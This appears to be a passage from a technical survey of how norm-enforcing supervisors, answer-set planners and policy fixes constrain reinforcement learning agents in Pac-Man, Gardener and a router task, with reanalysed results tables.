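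Another weakness of the score is that the pseudocode counts every applied rule, including those that are not norms of conduct. In the dissertation's translation, a constitutive norm such as "moving west counts as heading home" also produces a rule that if west is obligatory, so is heading home. This rule applies only when the supervisor assumes west, so it would raise the score for west by one even though it expresses no obligation that Pac-Man has fulfilled.

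Neufeld acknowledges that there is no general proof that the chosen move causes the fewest violations, and that one would have to check this for each norm base. The 2024 paper instead counts the statements that are obligatory but do not hold after the move. Entering a norm twice then has no effect, because both copies require the same statement to hold. But "not killing" and "not swallowing" are still two statements, so the result still depends on the designer's vocabulary.

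### The cost of a query

The removal step needs only one run of SPINdle. When no move complied, the lesser-evil step took an average of 45.6 milliseconds (range 15 to 114), compared with 1.1 for an ordinary run. Five runs at the usual speed would take only 5.5 milliseconds, so the extra runs explain little of the difference. Neufeld and colleagues do not break the time down, but processing the log for each move may account for some of it.

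In principle, the running time stays manageable as the norm base grows. SPINdle's running time is proportional to the size of the theory, n. The lesser-evil step runs SPINdle once for each available move, and there are never more moves than items in the theory, so the total grows at most with n². Pac-Man never has more than five moves, so in practice the growth is linear. Neufeld and colleagues still warn that a query before every action could be too slow for agents that must process large amounts of data very quickly.

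One way to avoid queries during play is to run them all in advance. The "normative filter" proposed in the 2024 paper is a table that lists the number of violations for every action under every combination of the facts the norms refer to. For the merchant game, the table took 484 milliseconds to compute, and the agent could then look up the answers. But each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. The Pac-Man norm base refers to a separate fact for each cell that Pac-Man or a ghost might occupy, so the designer would first have to exclude impossible combinations, such as Pac-Man being in two places at once.

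### The violation log

Whenever the removal step leaves no moves, the supervisor saves a timestamped report with the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and the available moves. According to the 2024 paper, the report also contains the norms in formal notation and the least bad moves. Most of this information comes from the lesser-evil step, so producing the report takes almost no extra computation.

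A person can use these reports to reconstruct what happened. For vegan Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues found that nearly all the reports described Pac-Man caught between two ghosts. The dead end appeared only once in two thousand games. In the vegetarian version, the log also helped them find the power-pellet problem that led to the ban on entering danger.

After such a finding, the designer can edit the norm base without retraining the agent, and the new rules take effect the next time the supervisor builds a theory. Someone still has to read the reports and write the new rules, and Neufeld and colleagues left automating this to future work. New rules also can't prevent some violations. A ban on particular cells can keep Pac-Man out of a dead end, but two ghosts can trap it in any corridor.

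### Answer set programming in place of the prover

The supervisor can use other kinds of reasoner. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, advisors based on formal argumentation supervise the agent. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, kept the Pac-Man agent and its interface but replaced SPINdle with DLV, a solver for answer set programming (ASP).

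In answer set programming, the programmer describes what a solution must look like and the solver searches for sets of statements, called answer sets, that fit the description. An ordinary constraint rules out any answer set that violates it, while a weak constraint allows the answer set but adds a penalty, which has a weight and a level. The solver first minimises the total penalty at the highest level, then at each lower level in turn.

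For every action, the solver guesses whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. Ordinary constraints eliminate answer sets in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, in which the agent omits an obligatory action, or in which it performs a forbidden one. Each norm is then a weak constraint. For an obligation to do a, it has the form

:~ −O(a). [w : l]

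which charges a penalty of weight w at level l if a is not obligatory in the answer set.

This approach treats violations differently from defeasible deontic logic because no answer set can contain both an obligation and its violation. If Pac-Man cannot obey a norm, the solver leaves the obligation out of the answer set and applies the penalty. A contrary-to-duty obligation therefore cannot depend on the violation itself, so its condition is that the agent does not do what the first norm requires.

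Hatschka and colleagues tried this out on "weak vegan" Pac-Man, which has three norms:

- Pac-Man must not eat the blue ghost (level 3).
- Pac-Man must not eat the orange ghost, unless it has already eaten a ghost (level 2).
- After eating a ghost, Pac-Man must stop for one move (level 2).

In the corridor with the blue ghost to the west and the orange one to the east, going west incurs a penalty at level 3 and going east incurs one at level 2. The solver chooses east, and would do so no matter how many level 2 norms this broke, so splitting a level 2 norm into several can no longer outweigh the protection of the blue ghost. Splitting a norm still increases its total penalty within its level, but the designer can compensate by adjusting the weights, whereas with SPINdle's score the only way to give a norm more weight was to copy it.

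The table compares the two reasoners. Hatschka and colleagues used an agent trained on 250 games and tested it over 1,000. For the vegetarian norm, they compared their result with a score from an earlier batch of only 100 games, so the table also includes the 1,000-game result that Neufeld and colleagues reported.

| Norm base and reasoner | Games won | Average score (maximum) | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game | Average running time |
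|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan, SPINdle | 90.7% | 1209.86 (1708) | 0.023 / 0.020 | 10.1 s |
| Vegan, ASP | 91.2% | 1217 (1538) | 0.013 / 0.018 | 6.7 s |
| Vegetarian, SPINdle, 100 games | 94% | 1413.80 (1742) | 0.01 / 0.79 | 9.8 s |
| Vegetarian, SPINdle, 1,000 games | 89.3% | 1343.8 (1750) | 0.00 / 0.79 | not reported |
| Vegetarian, ASP | 90.6% | 1366 (1751) | 0.001 / 0.788 | 6.5 s |
| Weak vegan, ASP | 89.9% | 1204 (1731) | 0.002 / 0.043 | 6.7 s |

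The SPINdle version took about 50% longer than the ASP version, which is the clearest difference between them. With the vegan norm, Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts in 1,000 games under the ASP version and 43 under SPINdle, but the ghosts move at random, and a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

For the vegetarian norm, Hatschka and colleagues reported that their ASP version won fewer games and scored lower, and suggested that it avoided eating blue ghosts even when that meant losing. In the 1,000-game comparison, however, the ASP version won slightly more games and scored slightly higher than the SPINdle version, so this explanation is unnecessary. The ASP version ate one blue ghost, while the SPINdle version ate practically none.

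The ASP version still requires norms to be translated into moves. In the program they ran, Hatschka and colleagues replaced the norms about eating ghosts with bans on moving towards scared ghosts. They also point out that weights and levels make every norm comparable with every other, even where there may be no right answer about which matters more. Norms about maintaining a condition are harder still. In their example, an agent obliged to keep a child dry must refrain from splashing the child, and may also have to keep the child indoors when it is about to rain.

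## How different norm bases changed Pac-Man's play

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor in two rounds. In the first, published in 2021, each agent trained on 100 games and played 100 test games. In the second, published in 2022, agents trained on 250 games and played 1,000 test games. The norm bases ranged from the plain vegan norm to bans on whole regions of the maze.

The table gives the results of both rounds. The "safe" policy avoids all ghosts, the "hungry" policy hunts edible ghosts, and the random agent chooses its moves at random.

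| Norm base | Policy | Training / test games | Games won | Average score (maximum) | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | – / 1,000 | 0% | −445.44 (−111) | 0.008 / 0.006 |
| None | Safe | 100 / 100 | 88% | 1189.4 (1526) | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| None | Safe | 250 / 1,000 | 90.5% | 1208.11 (1544) | 0.007 / 0.06 |
| None | Hungry | 100 / 100 | 87% | 1503.5 (2133) | 0.89 / 0.81 |
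| None | Hungry | 250 / 1,000 | 90.9% | 1607.6 (2141) | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Vegan | Random | – / 1,000 | 0% | −449.13 (−166) | 0 / 0.003 |
| Vegan | Safe | 100 / 100 | 89% | 1193.39 (1526) | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Vegan | Safe | 250 / 1,000 | 91.4% | 1216.67 (1547) | 0.005 / 0.015 |
| Vegan | Hungry | 100 / 100 | 92% | 1211.67 (1350) | 0 / 0 |
| Vegan | Hungry | 250 / 1,000 | 90.7% | 1209.86 (1708) | 0.023 / 0.020 |
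| Vegetarian | Random | – / 1,000 | 0% | −446.96 (−111) | 0 / 0.008 |
| Vegetarian | Hungry | 100 / 100 | 94% | 1413.8 (1742) | 0.01 / 0.79 |
| Vegetarian | Hungry | 250 / 1,000 | 89.3% | 1343.8 (1750) | 0 / 0.79 |
| Vegetarian, trap cells banned | Hungry | 100 / 100 | 87% | 1336.2 (1747) | 0 / 0.88 |
| Vegetarian, trap cells banned | Hungry | 250 / 1,000 | 90.1% | 1361.06 (1751) | 0 / 0.81 |
| Vegan, power pellets banned ("cautious") | Hungry | 250 / 1,000 | 13.9% | 28.36 (1340) | 0 / 0 |
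| Vegan, 3 by 4 regions banned ("over-cautious") | Hungry | 250 / 1,000 | 0% | −174.95 (176) | 0 / 0 |
| Vegan, any ghost permitted after a violation | Hungry | 250 / 1,000 | 91.4% | 1231.7 (1937) | 0.048 / 0.049 |
| Vegan, same colour permitted after a violation | Hungry | 250 / 1,000 | 90.6% | 1215.83 (1733) | 0.025 / 0.043 |

Many of the differences in win rate are noise. If an agent's true win rate is 90%, its result over 100 games will typically be off by about 3 percentage points, and over 1,000 games by about 1. So we can learn little from the first round's range of 87% to 94% about which norm base made winning harder. In the second round, the trained agents all won between 89.3% and 91.4% of their games, except under the cautious and over-cautious bans.

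### What the vegan norm cost

Without a supervisor, the hungry agent won 90.9% of its 1,000 games, averaged 1607.6 points and ate 1.74 ghosts per game. Under the vegan norm, it won 90.7%, averaged 1209.86 points and ate 0.043 ghosts per game. The norm prevented over 97% of the ghost-eating and lowered the average score by 398 points, with no measurable effect on winning.

Most of the lost points come from eating 1.7 fewer ghosts at 200 points each, which accounts for 339 points. The slightly lower win rate accounts for another 2. The remaining 56 or so must come from longer games or uneaten pellets, since nothing else affects the score. A likely reason is that the hungry policy still heads for scared ghosts and has to take a detour when the supervisor blocks the last step.

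The number of ghosts eaten also depended on the policy underneath the supervisor. With the same norm base, Pac-Man ate 20 ghosts in 1,000 games under the safe policy and 43 under the hungry policy. The supervisor looks only one move ahead, so it can't stop a hungry Pac-Man from walking into a corridor where it will soon have no compliant move.

It is less clear how much the supervisor improved on the safe policy alone. The unsupervised safe agent reportedly ate 7 blue ghosts and 60 orange ones. This imbalance is strange because both ghosts move at random and the hungry agent ate equal numbers of each. If the orange figure should be 0.006 instead of 0.06, the orange count drops to 6 and the total from 67 to 13, which means the supervised agent did no better than the unsupervised one.

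In the first round, the hungry agent ate no ghosts in 100 vegan games, while the safe agent ate three. Neufeld and colleagues described the hungry agent's result as full compliance, but the agent did eat ghosts in the longer test. At the rate in that test, it would complete 100 games without eating a ghost only once or twice in a hundred attempts, so its shorter training may also have contributed to the first result.

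Pac-Man can score at most 1370 points without eating ghosts, and at most 1570 if it eats one. The hungry vegan agent's best score in the second round was 1708, so it must have eaten at least two ghosts in that game despite the norm.

In the second round, the random agent ate the fewest ghosts of the three agents under the vegan norm, three in 1,000 games, but it lost every game. An agent that plays badly seldom gets the chance to eat a ghost, so a low count is evidence of a good norm base only if the agent also plays well.

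### Learning the same restraint from demonstrations

Noothigattu and colleagues had obtained similar behaviour from 100 demonstrations, in work whose journal-track version is *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019). People would normally supply the demonstrations, but for this experiment the researchers trained an agent to do so. They still had to specify the rule to train this agent, which they did with a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost. They then replaced 3% of its moves with random ones to imitate human error.

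The agent inferred its reward function by inverse reinforcement learning. The table shows the resulting weights, along with those it inferred from 100 games played by a policy that simply maximised the score. Only the proportions within each column matter.

| Event | Points in the game | Weight inferred from score-maximising play | Weight inferred from restrained play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a pellet | +10 | +2.44 | +2.84 |
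| Winning | +500 | +138.80 | +55.07 |
| Eating a scared ghost | +200 | +282.49 | −970.59 |
| Losing | −500 | −949.17 | −234.34 |

The agent inferred from restrained play that eating a ghost is about four times as bad as losing the game. The middle column shows how rough such inferences are. In the real game a win is worth two and a half ghosts, but the inferred weights make a ghost worth twice as much as a win. Noothigattu and colleagues consider these weights almost equivalent to the real ones in the policy they lead to, which is what the method needs. But the weights would mislead anyone who took them as a statement of what matters in the game.

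An agent may learn little about scoring from demonstrations of what to avoid, so Noothigattu and colleagues added a second policy, trained on the ordinary game score, to the one trained on the restrained weights. They also added the switch described earlier.

The switch was a contextual bandit, a learning method that picks one of several options according to the current situation. Its only input was Pac-Man's distance from the nearest scared ghost. After each step, it received a sum of two returns, one in game points and the other in the inferred rewards, with their balance set by the weight λ. Each return included the estimated value of the next state. Hatschka and colleagues reported that Pac-Man ate around two ghosts per game at low values of λ.

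At moderate values of λ, the switch settled on using the restrained policy whenever at least one ghost was scared and the score-maximising policy the rest of the time. This makes sense because Pac-Man can break the norm only while a ghost is scared. An observer can also see which policy is in control at any moment.

Neufeld and colleagues compared their vegan results with an average of 1268.52 points and 0.03 ghosts per game. Those figures are for the restrained policy alone, without the switch. By these numbers, the two methods perform about equally well. The learned policy scored 50 to 60 points more, but over 100 games, each win that becomes a loss lowers the average by at least 10 points, so five or six games could explain the gap.

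In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) point out that the inferred weights blend the aims of the game with the intended moral penalty. The restrained policy's single reward function covers avoiding ghosts, winning and staying alive, so there is no separate standard for calling a move wrong. I think this is a fair objection to calling the policy "ethical", though the blend also lets the agent play a decent game on its own. A written norm base keeps the norms separate from the game's aims, so one can check whether a move is forbidden without judging whether it is good play.

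### States that force a violation

Vegan Pac-Man still ate some ghosts, mostly in states where it had no compliant move. Neufeld and colleagues prove that there are only two kinds of such states, the corridors and dead ends described in the previous section.

The proof first shows that the supervisor can fail to find a compliant move only if the vegan theory bans each available move separately. The theory only bans moves and never obliges Pac-Man to make one, so its conclusions cannot contradict each other.

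The range rules determine which scared ghosts can force a violation. Hatschka and colleagues note that only three positions matter: next to Pac-Man, two cells away in a straight line, or diagonally adjacent. Standing still breaks the norm only when a scared ghost is next to Pac-Man, so every forced violation involves at least one ghost in that position.

The rest of the proof goes by the number of exits:

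- With one exit, Pac-Man is in a dead end. A single ghost in the exit rules out both leaving and standing still.
- With two exits, Pac-Man is in a corridor or at one of the maze's 16 corners. The ghost beside it rules out one exit and standing still, and the second ghost has to rule out the other exit, which it can do from up to two steps away.
- With three or four exits, two ghosts cannot rule out every direction, so a compliant move remains.

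The last step holds in ordinary corridors but has the gap mentioned earlier where the maze opens out.

The proof also explains why the vegetarian norm did better. If only the blue ghost is off limits, Pac-Man can be trapped only in a dead end. In a corridor, it can always escape by eating the orange ghost or moving away from the blue one. Over 1,000 games, the hungry agent ate 23 blue ghosts under the vegan norm. Under the vegetarian norm, it ate no blue ghosts and about 790 orange ones.

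However, the proof covers only states in which the supervisor correctly determines that every move is forbidden, so it does not apply to the accident with the power pellet, where the supervisor classifies a move as compliant although none is.

### Banning the trap cells

In the first round, vegetarian Pac-Man ate one blue ghost in 100 games. Neufeld and colleagues used the violation reports and this case to identify four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply. These became the dangerous cells of the conditional ban. In the next 100 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts, and the researchers concluded that the new norm had eliminated violations.

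The evidence for this was a difference of one ghost eaten. Even if the ban had no effect and the true rate was one per 100 games, Pac-Man would eat no blue ghosts in more than a third of batches.

When Neufeld and colleagues repeated the test with 250 training games and 1,000 test games, vegetarian Pac-Man complied fully without the ban. They attribute this to the extra training. The dead end where a ghost can trap Pac-Man contains no food, so an agent that plays well has little reason to go there. The ban also no longer appeared to lower the win rate, which was 89.3% without it and 90.1% with it. In the first round, the win rate had fallen from 94% to 87% with the ban.

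Neufeld and colleagues still consider the ban a useful extra safeguard against a rare event, since it did not harm play. The weaker agent also helped by getting into situations that a better one avoids. This exposed a gap in the norms that testing only the finished agent would probably have missed.

They also acknowledge that such bans are not a general solution, because designers may not always find workable rules that keep an agent out of trouble. For vegan Pac-Man, banning every place where two ghosts could trap it would mean banning nearly every corridor.

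### How two forbidden cells ruined the game

The cautious norm base keeps Pac-Man away from the power pellets by banning him from two of the maze's 220 cells. Power pellets don't count as food, so Pac-Man can still win without eating them.

Under the cautious norm, Pac-Man ate no ghosts in 1,000 games. But its win rate fell from 90.7% under the plain vegan norm to 13.9%, and its average score fell from 1209.86 to 28.36. Not all of this drop comes from the 500 points for winning or losing. Without those points and the few from ghosts, Pac-Man averaged about 794 points per game from pellets minus steps under the vegan norm and only 389 under the cautious one, so it was already doing badly long before most games ended.

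Neufeld and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that a forbidden cell acts like a wall for Pac-Man but not for the ghosts. Banning the two cells creates four new dead ends, presumably one on each side of each power pellet. A ghost that follows Pac-Man into one can trap it. Eating the power pellet would save Pac-Man, but the norm takes precedence over the policy, so Pac-Man stays where it is and loses.

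The second reason is stalling. The policy comes from a game without the ban, so it continues to value the forbidden move and everything that would follow from it. Suppose that Pac-Man is just south of a power pellet, that moving north has a Q-value of 60, and that γ is 0.9. The supervisor removes north from the list. If the Q-values are accurate for the game without the ban, standing still is worth

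−1 + 0.9 × 60 = 53

because the agent loses a point for the step and expects to go north on the next turn. Going south and coming back is worth less, because it delays the same reward by another step:

−1 + 0.9 × 53 = 46.7

Pac-Man stands still unless some other direction is worth more than 53. On the next turn nothing has changed, so the supervisor removes north again and Pac-Man keeps waiting to make a move that the supervisor will never allow.

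The real agent approximates its Q-values from features, so its numbers would differ. But Neufeld and colleagues describe the same behaviour. Stopping is sometimes the second-best move, and Pac-Man then stays stuck until something in the game changes. Usually the change is that a ghost has moved, and it may be coming to eat him.

How much of the maze a ban covers is a poor guide to how much it changes Pac-Man's play. The vegan norm can forbid moves anywhere in the maze, but only for the short time that a scared ghost is close. The ban on power pellets always applies, and it covers two cells that the hungry policy has particular reason to visit, because eating a power pellet is the only way to make ghosts edible.

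Under the over-cautious norm base, which puts some of the food off limits, Pac-Man lost all 1,000 games, with an average score of −174.95, and again ate no ghosts. Whether that is a failure depends on the norm, because we would want an agent to give up its task rather than break certain prohibitions, and this supervisor will enforce a prohibition even then.

But the designer would get no warning from the violation log. Pac-Man can always comply with a ban on a region by standing still outside it, so the supervisor would always find a compliant move and report no violations, even if Pac-Man lost 1,000 games.

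An agent that takes the ban into account when choosing its route need not get stuck in this way. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a simulated community with arbitrary rules, including bans on entering certain zones or using certain doors. When they told the language model GPT-5.6 Sol which of these access rules applied, it completed its task without a violation in every test episode. Adding penalties to the reward worked much less well. A neural network trained by a form of Q-learning completed all its tasks without penalties, but only 10.7% with penalties for violations and collisions. The environment differs from Pac-Man in many ways, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that moving the norm into training won't solve the problem by itself.

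Researchers have since tried several remedies. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) has the agent plan several moves ahead. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the supervisor during training. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) builds on a supervisor that can filter moves, add penalties or do both.

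### Permission after a violation

Neufeld and colleagues also tried norm bases that become more lenient once Pac-Man has broken them. Under the "all-or-nothing" version, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but if it eats one it may eat any ghost for the rest of the game. Under the "switch" version, it may then eat only ghosts of the same colour as the one it has eaten. For the blue ghost, the two permissions are

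violated ⇝O eatBlueGhost

violatedBlue ⇝O eatBlueGhost

with matching rules for the orange one. The conditions are the persistent facts described earlier, so each permission lasts for the rest of the game.

| Norm base | Violations in 1,000 games | Ghosts eaten | Ghosts eaten with permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 55 | 97 | 42 |
| Switch | 57 | 68 | 11 |

With these norms, the number of ghosts eaten no longer measures how often Pac-Man broke a rule. The all-or-nothing agent's best score was 1937, which requires eating at least three ghosts, but only the first was a violation. In the switch version, Pac-Man could commit at most two violations per game, one for each colour. No logged game had more than one. In 11 of the 57 games with a violation, Pac-Man used the permission to eat a second ghost.

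Violations also seemed to become more common. Under the plain vegan norm, the hungry agent ate 43 ghosts, so it broke the norm in at most 43 games, compared with 55 and 57 here. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to how the rewards affected learning. Under the vegan norm, the agent rarely received the reward for eating a ghost, so that reward had little influence on its policy. With the permissions, one violation could lead to several rewards, and the agent learned to get into situations where eating a ghost was unavoidable.

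If this explanation is right, the result is worrying, because a rule meant to describe what happens after a violation gave the agent a reason to commit one. But the explanation works only if the agent learned from games played under the supervisor. Until Pac-Man eats its first ghost, both norm bases forbid exactly what the vegan norm forbids, so an agent with a fixed policy would commit its first violation equally often under all three.

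The increase could also be due to chance. Counts of around 50 typically vary by about 7 between runs, so the difference between two such counts typically varies by about 10. The observed differences were 12 and 14. One could distinguish the two explanations by repeating the test with a policy frozen before the permissions came into force and checking whether the increase remained.

Neufeld and colleagues concluded that the supervisor should influence learning as well as play, for example by withholding the reward for any outcome that results from a violation. In the all-or-nothing version, one would have to decide whether to also withhold the reward for ghosts that Pac-Man later eats with permission. Eating those ghosts is not itself a violation, but it is permitted only because of the first violation.

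### Eating only while standing still

The last norm base contains a contrary-to-duty obligation that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. Neufeld and colleagues modelled this on a puzzle James Forrester published in 1984, in which Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must murder him gently. The difficulty is to derive that Smith should be gentle without also deriving that he should commit murder.

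In the norm base, the new obligation is

eatGhost ⇒O Stop

For this rule to take effect, the supervisor has to work out which moves amount to eating a ghost. The reversed rules used for the vegan norm can't do this, because they only derive a ban on moving from a ban on eating. Neufeld and colleagues therefore added rules that infer eating from moving, such as one under which an obligation to move north towards a scared ghost counts as an obligation to eat it. They ranked these rules above the vegan norm so that the supervisor could assume a forbidden move and examine its consequences.

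In the test situation described earlier, one scared ghost is to the east and another is to the north-west, and each available move breaks one ban on eating ghosts. Without the new obligation, all the moves would therefore get the same lesser-evil score, and the policy would choose between them.

The new obligation leads Pac-Man to stop, though the state still counts as a violation of the vegan norm. Stopping here also makes Pac-Man less likely to eat a ghost, because the ghost might move away, whereas going east would take Pac-Man into the ghost's cell.

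This was a test of the supervisor's advice in one state, with no win rates or scores. Averages over whole games would probably have shown little, because such a rule applies so rarely. Hatschka and colleagues ran a similar rule over 1,000 games, the weak vegan norm base, which requires Pac-Man to stop for one move after eating a ghost. Its average score was 1204, compared with 1217 for the vegan norm. They attributed the difference to the time lost by stopping, but Pac-Man ate only about 45 ghosts in those games, and each stop lowers the score by one point, so stopping lowered the average by less than a twentieth of a point. The win rate was 1.3 percentage points lower, which alone accounts for the 13 points, since a loss scores 1,000 points less than a win. To measure such a rule's effect, an experimenter would have to collect the rare states in which it applies and play each of them out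 many times, with and without the rule.

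## Repairing a trained policy

The supervisor checks one move at a time, so it can't keep a hungry Pac-Man out of traps or stop it from stalling. Other methods look further ahead and change the policy itself, which requires a model of the environment.

### Policy fixes

Adam and Eiter designed policy fixes for norms that turn up after training. Their example is a self-driving car that obeys every traffic rule but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. Retraining takes time and the car still has to drive meanwhile, so a planner corrects the old policy until a new one is ready.

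The planner's model is a transition system. For every state and action it lists the states that may come next, without saying how likely each one is. The norms are maintenance norms, which the agent must comply with at every step, like the ban on eating ghosts. A violation of norm Φ in state s at time t carries a penalty p(Φ, s, t). To judge a policy π′, the planner considers every course of events σ that the model allows from now on and takes the one with the highest total penalty:

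worst(π′) = max over σ of Σ p(Φ, s, t)

A policy fix is a policy that makes this worst case as small as possible. If several policies tie, the planner chooses the one closest to the agent's original ranking of moves. For example, if Pac-Man's top-ranked move could lead to eating two ghosts, and its second and third choices could each lead to eating one, the planner takes the second choice. A fix is strict if its worst case is zero.

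Because the model has no probabilities, a plan that breaks the norm in one future out of a hundred ties with a plan that breaks it in ninety-nine. The agent then chooses between them by its preferences, which may well favour the riskier plan. The ranking also leaves out how much each move is worth, so a second-best move that is 1 point worse than the best counts the same as one that is 100 points worse.

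Finding a fix for the rest of a game takes far too much computation, so Adam and Eiter limit the plan to the next k steps. The agent can carry out the plan in full or make a new one after every move.

A plan of this kind is a fixed list of moves, so the planner somewhat overestimates danger. Suppose Pac-Man can escape a ghost by going east if the ghost goes west, and west if it goes east. Pac-Man can stay safe by reacting to the ghost, but no list of moves fixed in advance is safe. Replanning after every step lets Pac-Man react, but the planner evaluates each plan as if its moves couldn't change.

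### How the solver finds a plan

Adam and Eiter express the search in answer set programming, which Hatschka and colleagues had used to filter single moves. They illustrate the search with a game called Gardener, in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a target. Some cells contain plants, which stay put, and others contain frogs, which move one cell at a time in any direction. The agent kills any plant or frog whose cell it enters. It has learned to take the shortest route, and the new norm is that it must not kill.

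One part of the program guesses a move for each of the k steps and works out where the moves take the agent. For plants, a weak constraint is enough:

:~ player(T,C,R), plant(C,R). [1@2]

This adds a penalty of 1 whenever the agent is in the same column C and row R as a plant at time T. The penalty is at level 2, above the agent's preferences at level 1, so the preferences only matter when choosing among the plans that kill the fewest plants.

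Frogs are harder. If the solver simply guessed the frog's moves along with the agent's, it would accept plans that work only when the frog happens to hop out of the way. A second part of the program therefore checks the plan against every path the frog could take, using a technique called saturation:

1. The program guesses a path for the frog and derives ok(k) if the agent gets through all k steps without killing it.
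2. From ok(k) it derives sat, and from sat it derives every possible frog move at once, which produces one large "saturated" set.
3. It accepts the agent's plan only if this large set is an answer set.

An answer set must be minimal, so it can't contain a smaller set that also satisfies the rules. If even one path leads to a dead frog, the smaller set containing only that path satisfies the rules, so the solver rejects the plan.

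When no plan is safe against every path, the program can mark a step as "bad", which excuses it, and the solver keeps the number of bad steps as low as possible. However, the published excerpt's rule for excusing a step, ok(T) :- bad(T), does not require the agent to have complied before step T. Marking only the last step would therefore excuse the whole plan, and a plan with six possible deaths would need no more bad steps than a plan with one. Adding ok(T−1) as a condition would fix this.

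Strict obedience can also leave the agent standing still. The experiments therefore use a "utility-based" fix, which maximises the expected reward minus the worst-case penalty. Expected rewards can't be computed from the model, so a score based on the agent's preferences replaces them. In Gardener, the penalty for killing exceeds the score for any single move, and plans that return to an earlier state lose points to discourage walking in circles. The original preferences gain weight each time the agent revisits a cell. This helps the agent reach the target, but may make it walk through a plant after a few failed detours.

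Planning has to be fast enough to run during play. A rule that compares the full positions of the agent and a frog on a 100 by 100 grid expands into 100 million rules for every time step. Comparing columns and rows separately produces only 10,000 rules for each. Adam and Eiter also restrict the model to a window of radius r around the agent. The agent and a frog can each move one cell toward the other per step, so a frog outside the window can be safely ignored for only about r/2 steps. A six-step plan made with a radius of 5 can therefore miss a frog that enters the window from outside.

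### What planning ahead changed

The table shows results for Gardener on 100 by 100 grids where a quarter of the cells are walls. One set of maps has 1,000 plants, and the other has 250 plants and 250 frogs. The agent replans after every move.

| Planner | Plants killed (plants only) | Time per move | Plants / frogs killed (mixed maps) | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | – | 4.00 / 2.80 | – |
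| k = 1, r = 3 | 6.0 | 0.18 s | 2.02 / 1.24 | 0.28 s |
| k = 4, r = 3 | 3.5 | 0.20 s | 0.96 / 0.78 | 0.47 s |
| k = 6, r = 3 | 3.5 | 0.28 s | 0.86 / 0.64 | 1.44 s |
| k = 6, r = 5 | 2.7 | 0.41 s | 1.02 / 0.66 | 6.53 s |

Looking one step ahead prevented about half of the deaths, and looking four steps ahead prevented about 70%. On the maps with frogs, more planning than that helped little. The largest setting took almost a minute to start up and then 6.5 seconds per move, yet the agent killed about as many creatures as it did with the smaller window. Carrying out two moves of each plan before replanning halved the time without clearly hurting compliance.

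For Pac-Man, Adam and Eiter used the 20 by 11 maze from the supervisor tests and a 28 by 27 maze with four ghosts, and played 1,000 games per setting. Their vegetarian norm reverses the colours, so Pac-Man may eat only the blue ghost. The table shows the results for the hungry policy, with r = 5 in every setting that uses a planner.

| Maze and planner | Vegan: ghosts eaten per game | Vegan: won (average score) | Vegetarian: forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Vegetarian: won (average score) |
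|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by 11, none | 1.65 | 92% (1559) | 0.82 | 92% (1559) |
| 20 by 11, k = 1 | 0.02 | 91% (1209) | 0.00 | 91% (1362) |
| 20 by 11, k = 6 | 0.02 | 95% (1257) | 0.00 | 90% (1340) |
| 28 by 27, none | 2.28 | 81% (2581) | 1.68 | 81% (2581) |
| 28 by 27, k = 1 | 0.09 | 78% (2023) | 0.02 | 78% (2145) |
| 28 by 27, k = 6 | 0.03 | 88% (2212) | 0.02 | 83% (2243) |

Adam and Eiter point out that the planner with k = 1 amounts to the normative supervisor, and its results under the vegan norm in the smaller maze are almost identical to the supervisor's. Comparing k = 1 with k = 6 therefore shows the effect of foresight. In the smaller maze, compliance was already close to perfect and did not visibly change. In the larger maze, raising k from 1 to 6 reduced the number of ghosts eaten under the vegan norm from about 90 to about 30 per 1,000 games.

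More surprisingly, vegan Pac-Man won 88% of games in the larger maze with k = 6, compared with 78% with k = 1 and 81% with no norm. Differences this large are unlikely to be chance over 1,000 games, but Adam and Eiter don't explain them. The gain was smaller under the vegetarian norm, so plans that keep Pac-Man away from scared ghosts may also keep it out of reach when the ghosts become dangerous again. The planner took at most 54 milliseconds per move on average.

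A policy fix needs only a ranking of actions, which doesn't have to come from learning. In a third experiment, Adam and Eiter applied fixes with k = 3 to a network router that discards the content that has gone unused longest. One norm forbade the router to keep news for more than 10 time steps, and the other forbade it to discard government content less than 20 steps old. Over five simulated scenarios, violations of the news norm fell from 5,290 to 370, and those of the government norm fell from 287 to 88. All 88 occurred in one scenario, where requests for government content filled the router's 18 slots and made violations unavoidable. The router answered 24 requests from its cache with the fixes and 25 without them, which is too few to show whether the norms made the cache less effective.

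### Bringing fixes into training

A fix leaves the Q-values as they were, so the planner has to correct the same mistakes in every game. Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, moved the planning into the training of neural agents, so that the network can learn from the corrections. The name stands for "on-the-fly teaching of ethical norms to deep reinforcement learning agents". They compared it in Pac-Man with policy fixes for a neural agent. Neufeld and colleagues quote the results in a comparison with their own penalty-trained agents:

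| Method | Norm | Games won | Average score | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy fixes | Vegan | 88% | 792.63 | 0.19 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | Vegan | 89% | 824.84 | 0.06 |
| Policy fixes | Vegetarian | 74% | 899.71 | 0.05 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | Vegetarian | 88% | 1139.45 | 0.03 |

Under the vegan norm, training with the fixes cut violations by about two thirds and hardly changed the win rate. Under the vegetarian norm, it mainly improved play, raising the win rate by 14 percentage points and the score by 240 points. This fits the idea that an agent plays better when its own estimates take the norm into account.

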